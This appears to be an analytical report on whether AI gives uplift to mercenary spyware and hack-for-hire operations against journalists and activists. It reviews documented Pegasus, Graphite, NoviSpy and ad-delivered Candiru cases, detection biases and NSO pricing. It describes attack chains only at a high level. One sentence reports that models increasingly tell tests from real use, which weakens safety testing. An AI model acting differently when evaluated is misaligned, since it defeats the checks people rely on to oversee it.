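# Estimating how much AI helps hacking operations against civil society

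## What is being estimated, and for whom

Mercenary spyware is surveillance software that private companies sell to governments, together with the means to install it covertly. Governments have used it against criminal suspects, but also against journalists, human rights workers and political opponents. Hack-for-hire is a simpler trade in which a client pays people to break into chosen accounts or devices, usually by phishing, which means sending messages that trick the recipient into giving up access. Both trades developed without much help from artificial intelligence. AI systems can now write fluent messages, search software for flaws and summarise documents in bulk, but it is an open question whether, and by how much, this makes such operations cheaper, faster, more numerous or more likely to succeed.

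The commercial spyware market is large and opaque. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) estimates that around 100 countries have bought commercial intrusion software, up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). In *Mythical Beasts*, Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025) traced 561 companies, investors and individuals across 46 countries involved in the spyware business between 1992 and 2024, which they consider only a sample. The best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, documents a 2026 Pegasus infection on the phone of the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement.

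### The people on the receiving end

Civil society means journalists, NGOs, activists, lawyers and opposition figures who act outside government and business. *Mitigating cyber threats with limited resources* (2024), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and nine partner agencies, uses a slightly different definition that includes think tanks, faith groups, academics and diaspora communities. It classes all of these as high-risk because they face a high threat and have little capacity to defend themselves.

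Civil society groups have little capacity to defend themselves, mostly for mundane reasons. Many have no internal IT support and fall behind on updates and password management. Attackers also target personal email accounts and phones, so even a group with a well-run office network may have staff who keep their sources' names on a device that nobody else looks after. A freelance reporter usually can't pay for managed phones and a team to monitor them, as a bank can, and the job requires a public profile and a willingness to hear from strangers.

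The likely adversary is a state, which may also control the police and the courts where the target lives. CISA, drawing on industry reporting, names Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as the main sources of state attacks on civil society, and adds that think-tank research points to many other governments. The four-country list probably understates the role of spyware customers, because security companies build such lists largely by tracking state hacking groups, and a government that buys Pegasus doesn't need its own group.

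Hacking a phone can also harm people other than its owner. In Google's *Buying Spying* (2024), Carlos Dada, director of the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro, describes what happened when the outlet disclosed Pegasus infections on his phone and those of 21 colleagues: "We lost all our sources the day we published." Relatives can also become targets. In *John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2022), Scott-Railton says that spyware operators targeted the wife and colleagues of Javier Valdez, a Mexican journalist who covered drug trafficking, shortly after a cartel killed him.

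All this makes the attacks hard to count. Civil society groups rarely have the commercial security products that supply data for the industry's statistics, and CISA concedes that this gap hinders accurate measurement. Many victims learn of an attack only when a technology company sends a threat notification, warning that they appear to have been targeted with advanced spyware. The number of known cases is therefore best treated as a minimum.

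### How an operation works

Phones are hard to break into, largely because their makers isolate each app from the others. An ordinary app can't read another app's messages without permission, so an attacker who wants everything on the device has to get past several barriers. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to get past one of them. An exploit chain uses several flaws in sequence to take control of the device. Google reports that such chains often include three or four zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. Once a fix is released, the flaw is called an n-day, and attackers can still use it against phones that haven't been updated.

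Some chains need the victim's help, typically a tap on a link. Operators can try to get it through spear-phishing, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to one person or organisation. A zero-click infection needs no action by the target. Scott-Railton told Congress that the phone can be on a bedside table while the operator is on another continent. The owner can do little or nothing to prevent the infection.

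Hack-for-hire crews often don't need exploits, since they can get into a mailbox with a stolen password. Carnegie Endowment (2024) separates their tailored intrusion services from off-the-shelf hacking products, and lists zero-click exploits as another product on the same market. The NCSC made similar distinctions in a 2023 assessment, summarised in Digital Watch's *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services*. The assessment found that the main customers for zero-days are states and the companies that sell intrusion tools to states.

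An operation against one person runs through six steps, known together as the attack chain:

1. Choosing the target. The client decides whom to watch, and someone then researches that person. One firm in Intellexa, an alliance of spyware companies, specialised in finding details such as a target's phone number and type of device.
2. Obtaining a way in. A spyware vendor develops exploits with its own staff or buys them from independent researchers and brokers. A hack-for-hire crew more often needs a believable pretext.
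3. Delivering it. The attack reaches the target through a message, a malicious app, an interception of network traffic or a zero-click exploit.
4. Installing the spyware. The exploit chain does its work, and the surveillance software settles on the phone. Crews that only want a password skip this step.
5. Collecting data. The operator gathers messages, email, photographs and location, and can switch on the microphone. Scott-Railton adds that Pegasus can take the credentials a phone uses for cloud accounts, so that access may outlast the infection.
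6. Using the data. Someone has to read or listen to what comes back and act on it: an arrest, a smear, another name for the target list.

The vendor builds the exploits, the spyware and the servers that control it. According to Google, the government customer picks the target, crafts the campaign that delivers the spyware and watches the results. Google's five-step chain covers only the infection of the device, from delivery to sending data back to the attacker. An estimate of AI's effect also needs to include the search for flaws, which happens long before delivery, and the reading of stolen material, which happens after the last of Google's steps.

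Some of the six steps are harder than others. A bottleneck is a step whose cost or difficulty limits the whole operation, so making any other step cheaper or easier may change very little.

### Capability, uplift and harm

Uplift is how much access to AI changes the cost, speed, number or success of attacks, relative to a baseline. The baseline is what attackers achieve, and at what cost, without significant help from AI. A claim about uplift therefore requires evidence about attacks both with and without that help, and a demonstration of an AI system provides only the former.

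Hacking without AI is getting harder to observe. In January 2024, the NCSC judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that attackers of every type and skill level were already using AI to some degree. Operations from before that date give the cleanest comparison, but it is imperfect because phone makers have kept adding defences.

Arguments about AI and hacking often conflate three questions. The first is about capability, or whether an AI system can do a task such as finding a flaw in a program. Researchers can test this without involving an attacker. The second is whether the system helps a given attacker, which depends on what the attacker could already do and whether the task was holding them back. The third is whether more harm follows, which depends at least as much on governments, contracts, courts and the target's own precautions as on software.

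How much an AI system helps can differ between attacks on the same person, even if its capability stays the same. An early Pegasus attack on the director of Centro Prodh, a Mexican human rights group, relied on text messages tailored to seem plausible to him. In 2022, Pegasus infected his phone again without his having to touch anything. An AI system that writes excellent deceptive messages might have improved the earlier attack, but it would not have helped deliver the later one.

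The fact that attackers use AI is weak evidence of how much it helps them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence from AI companies that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. This is good evidence of adoption, but people adopt tools that save them only ten minutes, and a count of users doesn't show what they would have achieved without the tool. The report also warns that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A finding that a system lacks some dangerous capability therefore deserves less confidence than it once did.

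Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) finds little evidence that spyware causes state surveillance, harassment or murder, all of which are older than spyware. It also finds abundant evidence of abuses that spyware made easier, or perhaps possible in the first place, particularly against people living abroad. Both findings can be true because a state usually wants to silence a critic before it turns to spyware, and spyware affects which critics it can reach.

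Commercial terms also affect whether helping a spyware vendor leads to more victims. Scott-Railton believes that NSO often sells Pegasus by the number of simultaneous infections, and that a customer with ten licences could move them from phone to phone and infect hundreds of people in a year. If AI halved the vendor's cost of finding flaws, but the vendor kept the saving and the customer still had ten licences, AI would have helped the vendor but the number of victims might not change.

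### Four kinds of attacker

An established spyware vendor already has exploit developers, suppliers and paying customers, and can break into phones without AI. Security Boulevard's *Spyware Makers Topped Google’s List of Zero-Day Exploits for the First Time* reported that Google tracked 90 zero-days in real attacks in 2025 and, for the first time, attributed more of them to spyware vendors than to state espionage groups. The true number is surely higher, since this counts only the flaws that somebody caught. AI might help such a vendor replace exploits more cheaply and quickly as phone makers fix the flaws behind them, and so serve more customers.

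Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* (2026) argues that AI lowers the capital a new vendor needs to get started, because it reduces the time and rare expertise needed to find flaws. This is plausible, but a new vendor must also find governments willing to buy, and cheaper exploits don't obviously help with that. Graham and colleagues show that much of this business runs through resellers and brokers who connect vendors to new regions. Of the 130 entities they added to their dataset in 2025, only four were vendors.

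A hack-for-hire crew relies mostly on deceiving people, and it may have no use for a zero-day. It is more likely to be limited by language, research time and the number of conversations its members can keep going.

The fourth case is a state agency that builds its own tools. Scott-Railton distinguishes the few states with the trained scientists to do this from "pay-to-play" governments, which have money but no pipeline of such scientists. *Mythical Beasts* (2026), a later brief in the Atlantic Council's series, likewise gives limited in-house capacity as one reason many states buy on the open market. If AI made up for some of the missing expertise, a pay-to-play government might stop buying and build its own tools. At first, this could change the supplier without changing the number of victims. Over time the effect could be larger, because an agency that owns its spyware has no licence cap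 and isn't affected by sanctions on vendors.

The NCSC's 2024 assessment contains a rare forecast of how much AI would help different attackers at different steps. The forecast ran to 2025, so its value now lies in its reasoning. Its scale, from lowest to highest, is minimal uplift, moderate uplift, "uplift" and significant uplift.

| Activity | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, petty criminals, hacktivists |
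|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deception, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network after entry | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

In the row for malware and exploits, NCSC analysts expected AI to help companies selling to states less than it helped amateurs. A professional exploit developer gained little from the AI of 2024, while a novice gained something because they started from almost nothing. The qualifier "from a low base" matters because a novice can improve a great deal and still be unable to hack an up-to-date phone. The analysts expected the top states to gain more than the vendors because those states might hold enough high-quality malware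 to train their own specialised models. So an attacker's gain depends on existing skill, on which step is the bottleneck, and on the data and money available to adapt the AI. The middle column also groups vendors with capable states and criminal gangs, so it is little use for telling an established vendor from a new one.

The forecast assumed no AI breakthrough before 2025 and flagged zero-day development as an area where a breakthrough would matter. The May 2025 follow-up, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, now ranks AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of flaws as probably the most significant development ahead, and expects the commercial intrusion sector to build AI into its products. It still expects only highly capable states to get the full benefit in the near term. The 2026 Atlantic Council article expects even moderately resourced vendors to gain a great deal.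 It could draw on another year of AI progress, including Google's report of the first case in which hackers used AI to discover and exploit a zero-day, but it gives no figure for what any vendor has saved.

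## Documented spyware campaigns against journalists and NGOs

The best evidence for the baseline comes from published forensic research, in which researchers examine a victim's phone, computer or network traffic for traces of an attack. Citizen Lab, Amnesty International's Security Lab and Access Now, a digital rights organisation that runs a security help desk, produce much of this research on civil society.

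Below, a target is someone an operator tried to infect, and an infection is a successful attempt. News coverage often treats the two as the same, which makes some headline figures seem more certain than they are.

### Pegasus at Al Jazeera and in Jordan

In January 2020 the Qatari news network Al Jazeera asked Citizen Lab for help after suspicious messages arrived on a device that its staff used to contact people for comment. The researchers monitored the device's internet traffic and, according to a story carried by edition.mv, found it secretly sending data to a hostile server. Newslaundry's *Spyware allegedly used to 'hack' phones of Al Jazeera journalists* (2020) reports that Pegasus had infected the personal phones of 36 journalists, producers, anchors and executives. The spyware arrived by a zero-click attack through Apple's iMessage, using a flaw that Apple has since fixed. Digital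 Rights Monitor, reprinting a TechCrunch article, traces the discovery to one reporter, Tamer Almisshal, who suspected that someone had hacked his phone.

Attribution in such cases means identifying both the company that made the spyware and the customer that used it against a journalist. Citizen Lab traced the infections to NSO Group. The customers were less certain. Newslaundry cites a Guardian report that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had probably ordered the attack. Citizen Lab's *The Great iPwn* (2020) describes both countries as apparent NSO customers by 2017, and both were in a bitter dispute with Qatar, which is consistent with the attribution but does not prove it.

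Operators also used Pegasus in Jordan, where Access Now's *Between a hack and a hard place* documents at least 35 people targeted between 2019 and September 2023. Access Now and Citizen Lab found traces of the spyware on the devices of 30 of them, and Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project identified the other five. Sixteen were journalists or media staff, eight were human rights lawyers, five were activists, four represented NGOs, one was a politician and one was an information technologist. Operators used zero-click attacks and malicious links, and some of those who sent the links posed as journalists looking for a quote.

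The number of people infected may be lower than 35, because investigators couldn't tell whether attacks on two of the lawyers had worked. Both lawyers received text messages with suspicious links on Android phones in March 2020. Others were infected repeatedly. Pegasus infected the phone of Hosam Gharaibeh, a radio director, at least nine times between 2020 and 2022, and three further attempts failed. Daoud Kuttab, a columnist, had three infections and seven other attempts. Loay Obeidat, a lawyer and former judge, had three infections and two attempts that left no sign of success.

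Together, these histories include 15 infections and 12 other attempts. The share that succeeded, a little over half, is not a reliable estimate of the overall success rate, because investigators examined phones whose owners already had some reason for concern, and people whose phones resisted every attempt are much less likely to appear in such a report. The histories are better evidence of persistence, since an operator who comes back nine times presumably considers each infection worth the money and effort. Access Now also observed that Lockdown Mode, an iPhone setting that disables some features for extra security, appeared to block some attempts.

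Access Now confidently identifies the spyware as Pegasus but is more reserved about which customer used it. It places the attacks within a domestic crackdown in Jordan, and many of the victims had worked on or covered a teachers' strike and the forced closure of the teachers' union. It urges all governments, including Jordan's, to stop using Pegasus. The choice of targets strongly suggests a client inside the country, but this is an inference.

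### Serbia and Italy

The most recent cases are in Serbia. In 2026 the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, documented at least 14 people who had received threat notifications from Apple, including student protesters, activists and an opposition member of parliament. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirmed that a zero-click attack had put Pegasus on one student's iPhone between December 2025 and January 2026, and did not rule out other infections. In October 2026 Citizen Lab reported, with high confidence, a further case involving Belgrade University's rector. It also reported that Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor, had received a notification.

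Starks (2026) reports in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* that investigators can rarely establish which customer ran a Pegasus attack. The SHARE Foundation noted that the Serbian infections occurred in the run-up to local elections in March 2026, which suggests a political motive but doesn't show who ran the attacks.

The same wave included a much cruder method, in which someone installs spyware with the phone in hand. Amnesty International found a new version of one such program, NoviSpy, on two devices. One infection came after the authorities took a student's phone during police questioning. Amnesty and the SHARE Foundation both think Serbian authorities were responsible. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty's Security Lab, told Starks that the evidence suggests infection during detention.

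AI can do little to help an agency that has the power to detain someone and take their phone. The agency doesn't need a believable message or a zero-click exploit, though it may still need a tool to unlock the device. This happens outside Serbia too. Citizen Lab's *Counterintelligence for civil society* includes a January 2026 finding that Jordan's security apparatus had used Cellebrite's data extraction products on civil society devices. A government that has trouble hacking a critic's phone remotely may be able to arrest the critic instead, at least if the critic lives within reach.

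The spyware used in Italy was Graphite, made by Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company founded in 2019 that claims to have safeguards against the abuses associated with NSO. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) analysed infected devices belonging to members of civil society and examined the use of Paragon's spyware in Italy. Unusually, the client has been publicly identified for some of the targets. Italian intelligence services targeted three activists, Luca Casarini, Beppe Caccia and David Yambio, according to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026). Italy's parliamentary intelligence oversight committee found the surveillance lawful, which the activists dispute.

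A second group of Paragon cases came to light after Apple sent a round of notifications on 29 April 2025. Citizen Lab examined the phones of two journalists who had received one. At least one of the phones had been targeted in a zero-click attack in January and early February 2025. SecurityWeek reports that the compromised phones were fully up to date at the time. Apple released a fix in February. Citizen Lab linked the operation to a single Paragon customer.

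In this last case, Paragon could already infect a fully updated iPhone without any action by its owner, so AI has little room to improve how established vendors deliver spyware.

### Infection through online advertising

In October 2026, Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* (2026) documented a second case involving Al Jazeera and gave the first public confirmation that attackers had delivered zero-click mercenary spyware through targeted advertising. An ad only had to appear on the screen to deliver the spyware. The spyware came from Candiru, an Israeli-founded vendor now operating as Integrity Labs, and the ads came from Discover-Tech, an Israeli company that presented itself as an ordinary advertising business. The attacks took place in 2024 and 2025. According to *Israel Was Inside Al Jazeera's Computers* (Eldin, 2026), an account by a former journalist at the network, Al Jazeera's security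 team noticed the intrusion and called in Citizen Lab.

Accounts differ on what the reported figure of at least 45 devices counts. Kaňuchová (2026), in *Inside the Spyware Pipeline Hidden in Online Advertising*, describes 45 devices as targeted, as does the headline of the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026). Meineck and Dachwitz (2026), in *Der Trojaner kam per Online-Werbung*, describe them as infected and apparently Windows computers. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, refers to devices used by at least 45 journalists, who may each have had several devices. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) expresses high confidence that attackers both targeted and infected devices at the network. The cautious reading is that the attackers targeted at least 45 devices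 and infected some or all of them.

The evidence that Candiru spyware targeted Al Jazeera devices is strong, but the evidence about Discover-Tech's purpose and customers is weaker. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*, separates what the researchers documented from what they inferred. They had network logs in which Al Jazeera devices repeatedly contacted Discover-Tech and then Candiru servers, and a spyware file from one compromised device that matched Candiru's known fingerprint. They inferred that Discover-Tech's main purpose was to serve spyware companies, and that particular accounts on its platform belonged to Candiru and two other firms. Reuters' *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say* (2026) reports that a second investigation, by the advertising security company Confiant, also linked some of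 the ads to Candiru. The two groups coordinated the timing of their publications, so their work wasn't completely separate, but their agreement still makes a basic error less likely.

Citizen Lab has high confidence about the vendor, but the client remains unknown. Eldin blames Israel in the title, though an Israeli vendor may have a foreign client. Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries* lists Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among Candiru's clients, which invites a comparison with the 2020 attack. However, Meineck and Dachwitz report technical signs that Saudi Arabia's foreign ministry was a target.

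Between March and June 2026, Discover-Tech bid on about 3.77 billion chances to show an ad and won roughly 442 million of them, according to Kaňuchová. These figures can't be used to estimate infections, because the records date from after the Al Jazeera attacks and Confiant told Reuters that the ads it could tie to Candiru were a tiny fraction of Discover-Tech's volume. Smalley reports that the ads sent millions of devices to Candiru's servers, probably for tracking and reconnaissance. The number of people hacked could be several orders of magnitude smaller than the number profiled.

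### The cases, step by step

The table sorts the evidence by the six steps of the attack chain. "Known" means investigators had direct technical evidence or an official acknowledgement. "Inferred" means investigators or the circumstances suggest an answer but don't establish it.

| Step | Al Jazeera, 2020 | Jordan, 2019–23 | Serbia, Pegasus | Serbia, NoviSpy | Italy and Graphite | Al Jazeera, 2024–25 |
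|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing the target | Inferred: Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Inferred: a domestic client | Unknown client | Inferred: Serbian authorities | Known for three activists; unknown client for two journalists | Unknown client |
| 2. Obtaining a way in | Known vendor; unknown how it got the exploit | Known vendor; unknown how it got the exploits | Known vendor; unknown how it got the exploit | Inferred: custody of the phone | Known vendor; unknown how it got the exploit | Known vendor; unknown how it got the exploit |
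| 3. Delivering it | Known: zero-click | Known: zero-click and links | Known for the student: zero-click | Inferred: by hand, in detention | Known for the journalists: zero-click | Known: targeted ads |
| 4. Installing the spyware | Known: 36 phones | Known for many people, unknown for some | Known: two people | Known: two devices | Known: journalists' and activists' devices | Known for some devices; exact number unclear |
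| 5. Collecting data | Known that data left one phone; contents unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred from leaked messages | Unknown | Unknown |
| 6. Using the data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: a leak to the press | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of what is firmly known concerns the third and fourth steps, delivery and installation, because they leave traces on the victim's side. Investigators can see little of the work done by the operator or vendor. For example, Citizen Lab can establish that Pegasus entered a phone through iMessage without learning whether NSO found the flaw itself or bought it from a broker, or how long it took to turn the flaw into an exploit.

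It is hard to document that an infection led to harm, even when the harm follows soon after. Jordanian authorities arrested Kuttab two weeks after his phone was first hacked, but the arrest was over an article he had written in 2019, which they didn't need spyware to find. In one NoviSpy case, a media outlet that favours Serbia's ruling party published private messages from a phone on which researchers later found the spyware. That suggests a link more strongly, though a phone's contents can leak in other ways.

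A Polish case shows more clearly how an operator can use stolen data. Krzysztof Brejza was running the opposition's election campaign when Pegasus infected his phone, and he told Rijtano that the operators got 85,000 messages covering ten years. National television then broadcast altered versions of his conversations. Somebody presumably had to search the messages for something worth using. According to Citizen Lab, Gulf governments reportedly pay spyware companies a premium for services that include analysing what the spyware captures. This suggests that the work is costly or difficult enough for some customers to outsource.

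### Where the reports mention AI

Access Now doesn't mention AI in its account of the Jordanian attacks, and neither does Starks on Serbia or Smalley on the advertising case. The 2020 attack on Al Jazeera and most of the Jordanian infections with known dates took place before chatbots became widely available at the end of 2022, so they are good evidence of what operators could do without modern language models.

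For the later attacks, the lack of any mention of AI is weak evidence that it wasn't used. An investigator examining an infected phone couldn't tell whether a person or an AI system had found the flaw used to infect it. Written messages are equally hard to judge. In July 2023 an attacker posed as a journalist interested in Jordan's new cybercrime law and sent Kuttab several malicious links. A person could easily have written those messages, but by then so could a chatbot. Access Now describes the approach as sophisticated but doesn't say whether AI was involved.

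Citizen Lab reports AI use when it can see it. For example, its list of investigations includes an "AI-enabled" influence operation aimed at overthrowing the Iranian government. Influence operations have to publish their fake images and posts, so researchers can inspect them, but spyware vendors keep their development work private. This difference is enough to explain why AI appears in reports on influence operations and not in those on spyware.

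The advertising case also shows that large-scale automation needn't involve a recent AI system. Discover-Tech could reach millions of devices through the systems advertisers use every day. Someone who saw only the sudden jump in the number of people profiled might well have guessed that AI caused it.

### How cases come to light

Many recent cases begin with a warning from a technology company. Citizen Lab treats an Apple notification as a high-confidence indicator of targeting. Establishing whether the attack worked and which product the attacker used requires further examination. In Serbia, such examinations found both Pegasus and NoviSpy in the same wave of cases.

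The recipient then has to find someone who can do that examination. In Jordan, successive rounds of Apple notifications, the latest in October 2023, led people to contact Citizen Lab or Access Now's help desk. Investigators look for traces that match what they already know about a spyware product, such as the web address of one of its servers. Finally, the victim has to agree to publication. Only 13 of the 35 people in Jordan agreed to be named. The Serbian student agreed to publication but asked not to be named, and Citizen Lab left out the exact date of infection to protect the student's privacy.

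Other cases start with a suspicion, as both Al Jazeera investigations did. Those investigations depended on an organisation that took the suspicion seriously and had network logs to share, which a freelancer is unlikely to have.

Leaked documents occasionally provide a check on forensic findings. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) draws on internal files from Intellexa, the alliance behind the Predator spyware. The files were consistent with Amnesty's own technical evidence and supported earlier research by Citizen Lab, Google and the security company Recorded Future. This agreement is good reason to believe investigators when they report an infection, but it is much less informative about infections they missed, because investigators can only match traces against products that somebody has already studied.

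### Why case counts are not attack rates

An attack appears in the public record only if it passes every stage of this process. Suppose, for illustration, that operators attack 1,000 people in a year. Technology companies warn 40% of them, 25% of those warned seek help, investigators find usable traces on 50% of the phones they examine, and 40% of the confirmed victims agree to publicity. The record will then contain 20 cases (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4). If the companies warn 80% of targets instead, the record will contain 40 cases, even though the number of attacks is the same.

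Nobody knows the values of these percentages, and they surely differ between countries and types of phone, so a count of known cases can't serve as an attack rate. An attack rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of journalists at risk in a country, and a way to count attacks that failed or went unnoticed, neither of which the forensic record provides.

In Jordan, the number of known Pegasus victims has depended heavily on detection. In January 2022 the public knew of one confirmed victim there. Researchers added four more in April 2022, and a later joint investigation found 35 people, at least one of them already known. Access Now believes these 35 are "just the tip of the iceberg". The attacks in that investigation went back to 2019, so a chart of victims by date of publication would show a steep rise after 2022 even though much of the activity was years old.

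The public record is also skewed towards civil society victims. Recorded Future (2025) observes that civil society is the main target in most publicly documented cases, but that recent evidence shows operators increasingly targeting executives and other people with valuable information. It expects operators to save costly spyware such as Predator for targets of high strategic value. The skew may arise partly because Citizen Lab and Access Now exist largely to help civil society, while a bank that finds spyware on its chairman's phone can hire a private firm and keep the attack secret. We therefore can't use the public cases to estimate what share of all spyware attacks targets journalists and activists.

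State secrecy keeps further cases, or at least the most useful facts about them, out of the public record. Rijtano reports that victims in Spain and Hungary say they couldn't get even basic information about their surveillance because the authorities cited national security. In Greece, a court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa in February 2026, but the people who ordered the surveillance remain unidentified. Lawsuits can sometimes fill such gaps. WhatsApp's case against NSO forced the disclosure of records that a phone examination would never reveal.

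### Why a later rise would be hard to attribute to AI

If the number of known cases doubles over the next two years, AI might be responsible, but several other changes would produce the same result. Apple could have become better at spotting attacks. The market could have grown, as the NCSC estimates it has since 2023. An election or a protest movement could have given existing customers more people they wanted to watch, as in Serbia. Vendors could have found another delivery route as effective as advertising. AI might also raise the count by helping investigators find traces they would previously have missed.

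Starks links to reporting from August 2026 in which investigators called the number of Apple users who had received a recent spyware alert unprecedented. More attacks, better detection, or both could explain the increase. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without knowing how Apple's methods changed between rounds of alerts, let alone estimate how much of the increase came from AI.

Because there are so few cases, a single discovery can also change the total enough to create or erase an apparent trend. The attacks on 45 Al Jazeera devices happened in 2024 and 2025, but all became public on one day in October 2026. If Al Jazeera's security team had missed the intrusion, the total for those years would be 45 lower, even though the same attacks would have happened.

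Reporting delays have the opposite effect, making recent counts too low. The two Jordanian lawyers received their suspicious messages in March 2020, and Access Now published its findings more than three years later. The Serbian student's infection took roughly eight months to become public. Any count of attacks in 2026 will therefore be incomplete for years, and an increase caused by AI could already be under way without showing up in the data. A flat count wouldn't rule out an increase either, because vendors that used AI to make their spyware harder to detect could attack more people while fewer cases came to light.

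A change in the kind of case might be more informative than a change in the number. If a new vendor with few staff and no known suppliers began to produce zero-click exploits as fast as NSO, AI would be a plausible explanation, although investigators would still have to rule out that the vendor had bought them. If carefully tailored approaches began to reach hundreds of minor activists instead of a few prominent ones, that would suggest that researching and deceiving each target took less work than before. Even then, investigators would have to combine forensic reports with evidence about costs and working methods, which a victim's phone rarely contains.

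## What a spyware operation costs and what limits it

Forensic reports can show that spyware reached a phone, but they almost never show what anyone paid for it. Most public figures on spyware costs come from one lawsuit. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued NSO Group in 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to install Pegasus on users' phones. A California court found NSO liable in December 2024, and NSO executives testified about prices, staff and customers at a jury trial over damages in spring 2025.

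Meta had an incentive to present numbers that made NSO look rich, and NSO had the opposite incentive. Cost figures also differ widely depending on what they measure. The vendor spends tens of millions of dollars a year, a government pays several million for access, and attacking one more person after that can cost the government almost nothing.

### What governments paid

The best-documented price comes from Sarit Bizinsky Gil, NSO's vice president of global business operations. In a deposition that Meta (2025) published, Gil recalls that the standard list price in Europe for 15 concurrent targets from 2018 to 2020 was around 7 million. Satter, who covered the trial for Reuters, gives the figure as $7 million and adds that the ability to hack phones outside the customer's country cost about $1 million or $2 million more.

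The lawyer asked about 15 targets "triggered only", then asked how much extra a customer paid for "covert vectors", meaning covert ways of installing the spyware. The contrast between the two terms suggests, but doesn't prove, that "triggered" refers to infections that the target has to set off, for example by tapping a link. If so, the $7 million didn't include zero-click attacks.

According to a WhatsApp court filing described in The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*, a damages expert testified that NSO charged up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence that included its WhatsApp installation methods. Gil's $7 million is a similar price, so it probably also bought about a year.

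A place is the ability to watch one phone at a time. Dividing $7 million by 15 places gives about $467,000 per place, or $533,000 to $600,000 with the foreign add-on. The price per place would equal the price per victim only if the customer watched the same 15 people for the whole year. Scott-Railton's account of customers moving licences from phone to phone suggests that they don't. The table shows how much this changes the price per victim, assuming a one-year licence at $7 million with every place always in use.

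| Time spent on each person | People watched in a year | Price per person |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 15 | $467,000 |
| Three months | 60 | $117,000 |
| One month | 180 | $39,000 |
| One week | 780 | $9,000 |

Real customers presumably left some places empty some of the time, which would raise the price per person.

Case documents allow a rough check. CTech's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack* reports a Meta calculation, based partly on NSO data, that the WhatsApp flaw brought NSO $61.71 million between the second quarter of 2018 and the second quarter of 2020. An internal document listed 1,223 people targeted through the flaw, or about $50,000 in revenue per person. The real figure is probably lower, because the list seems far from complete. Davis Polk's *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*, an account by Meta's lawyers, reports that NSO executives admitted using WhatsApp to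 install spyware on up to tens of thousands of devices. At 10,000 devices, the same revenue is about $6,000 per device. NSO told CTech that Meta's material was taken out of context and mixed with half-truths.

The user of spyware doesn't always pay for it. Satter reports that the CIA and the FBI together paid NSO $7.6 million, and cites earlier New York Times reporting that the CIA funded Djibouti's purchase while the FBI bought the product for testing. A poor government with a rich ally may therefore be able to get spyware it couldn't otherwise afford.

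### The cost of one more target

Once a customer had a free place, attacking another person took very little work. Josh Shaner, a former employee of an NSO affiliate in the United States, testified that the customer entered a phone number and pressed "Install", and the system did the rest. WhatsApp used such testimony to argue that customers played only a minimal part. NSO maintains that only its clients operate Pegasus and that it has no access to what they collect. The dispute is mainly about legal responsibility, and on either account each extra target takes little labour. Attacks that rely on links take more work because somebody still has to write a message that the target will believe.

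The larger cost of a zero-click attack is the risk of losing the exploit. Every infection gives someone another chance to notice it and get the flaw fixed, as happened after the 2020 attack on Al Jazeera. As an invented example, if replacing an exploit chain costs $3 million and each additional infection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it, each additional infection has an expected cost of $3,000. A vendor might therefore care whom its customers attack even if it has no interest in the targets' rights. A reporter whose employer has a security team is probably a riskier target than a suspected smuggler who wouldn't think to contact Citizen Lab.

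This low additional cost is bad for civil society because a government can justify a $7 million purchase as a tool against organised crime, then use a spare place on a critic, even if targeting that person is worth far less than $467,000 to it. CTech reports that the WhatsApp targets included 100 journalists and human rights activists, about 7% of the roughly 1,400 users targeted. This share is best read as a minimum because researchers had to work out who each person was. The figure covers only one vendor and one method of attack, but unlike the case counts in the previous section, it doesn't depend on victims seeking help, because WhatsApp detected the attack itself.

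### What NSO spent

NSO's largest known cost is research. CTech's *Meta defeats NSO in spyware case, wins $168M over WhatsApp hack* describes a 140-person research team with a $50 million budget, part of which was spent on finding and exploiting flaws in smartphones. Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025) gives a vaguer but consistent figure, reporting that NSO admitted spending tens of millions of dollars a year on developing ways to install its spyware, including through messaging apps, browsers and operating systems.

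NSO would need to sell a little over seven standard licences at the 2018–2020 European price to cover a $50 million research budget. This is only a rough guide to scale, since the budget and the price come from different years. It still shows why selling the same exploit to several governments is attractive, because most of the cost comes before the first sale.

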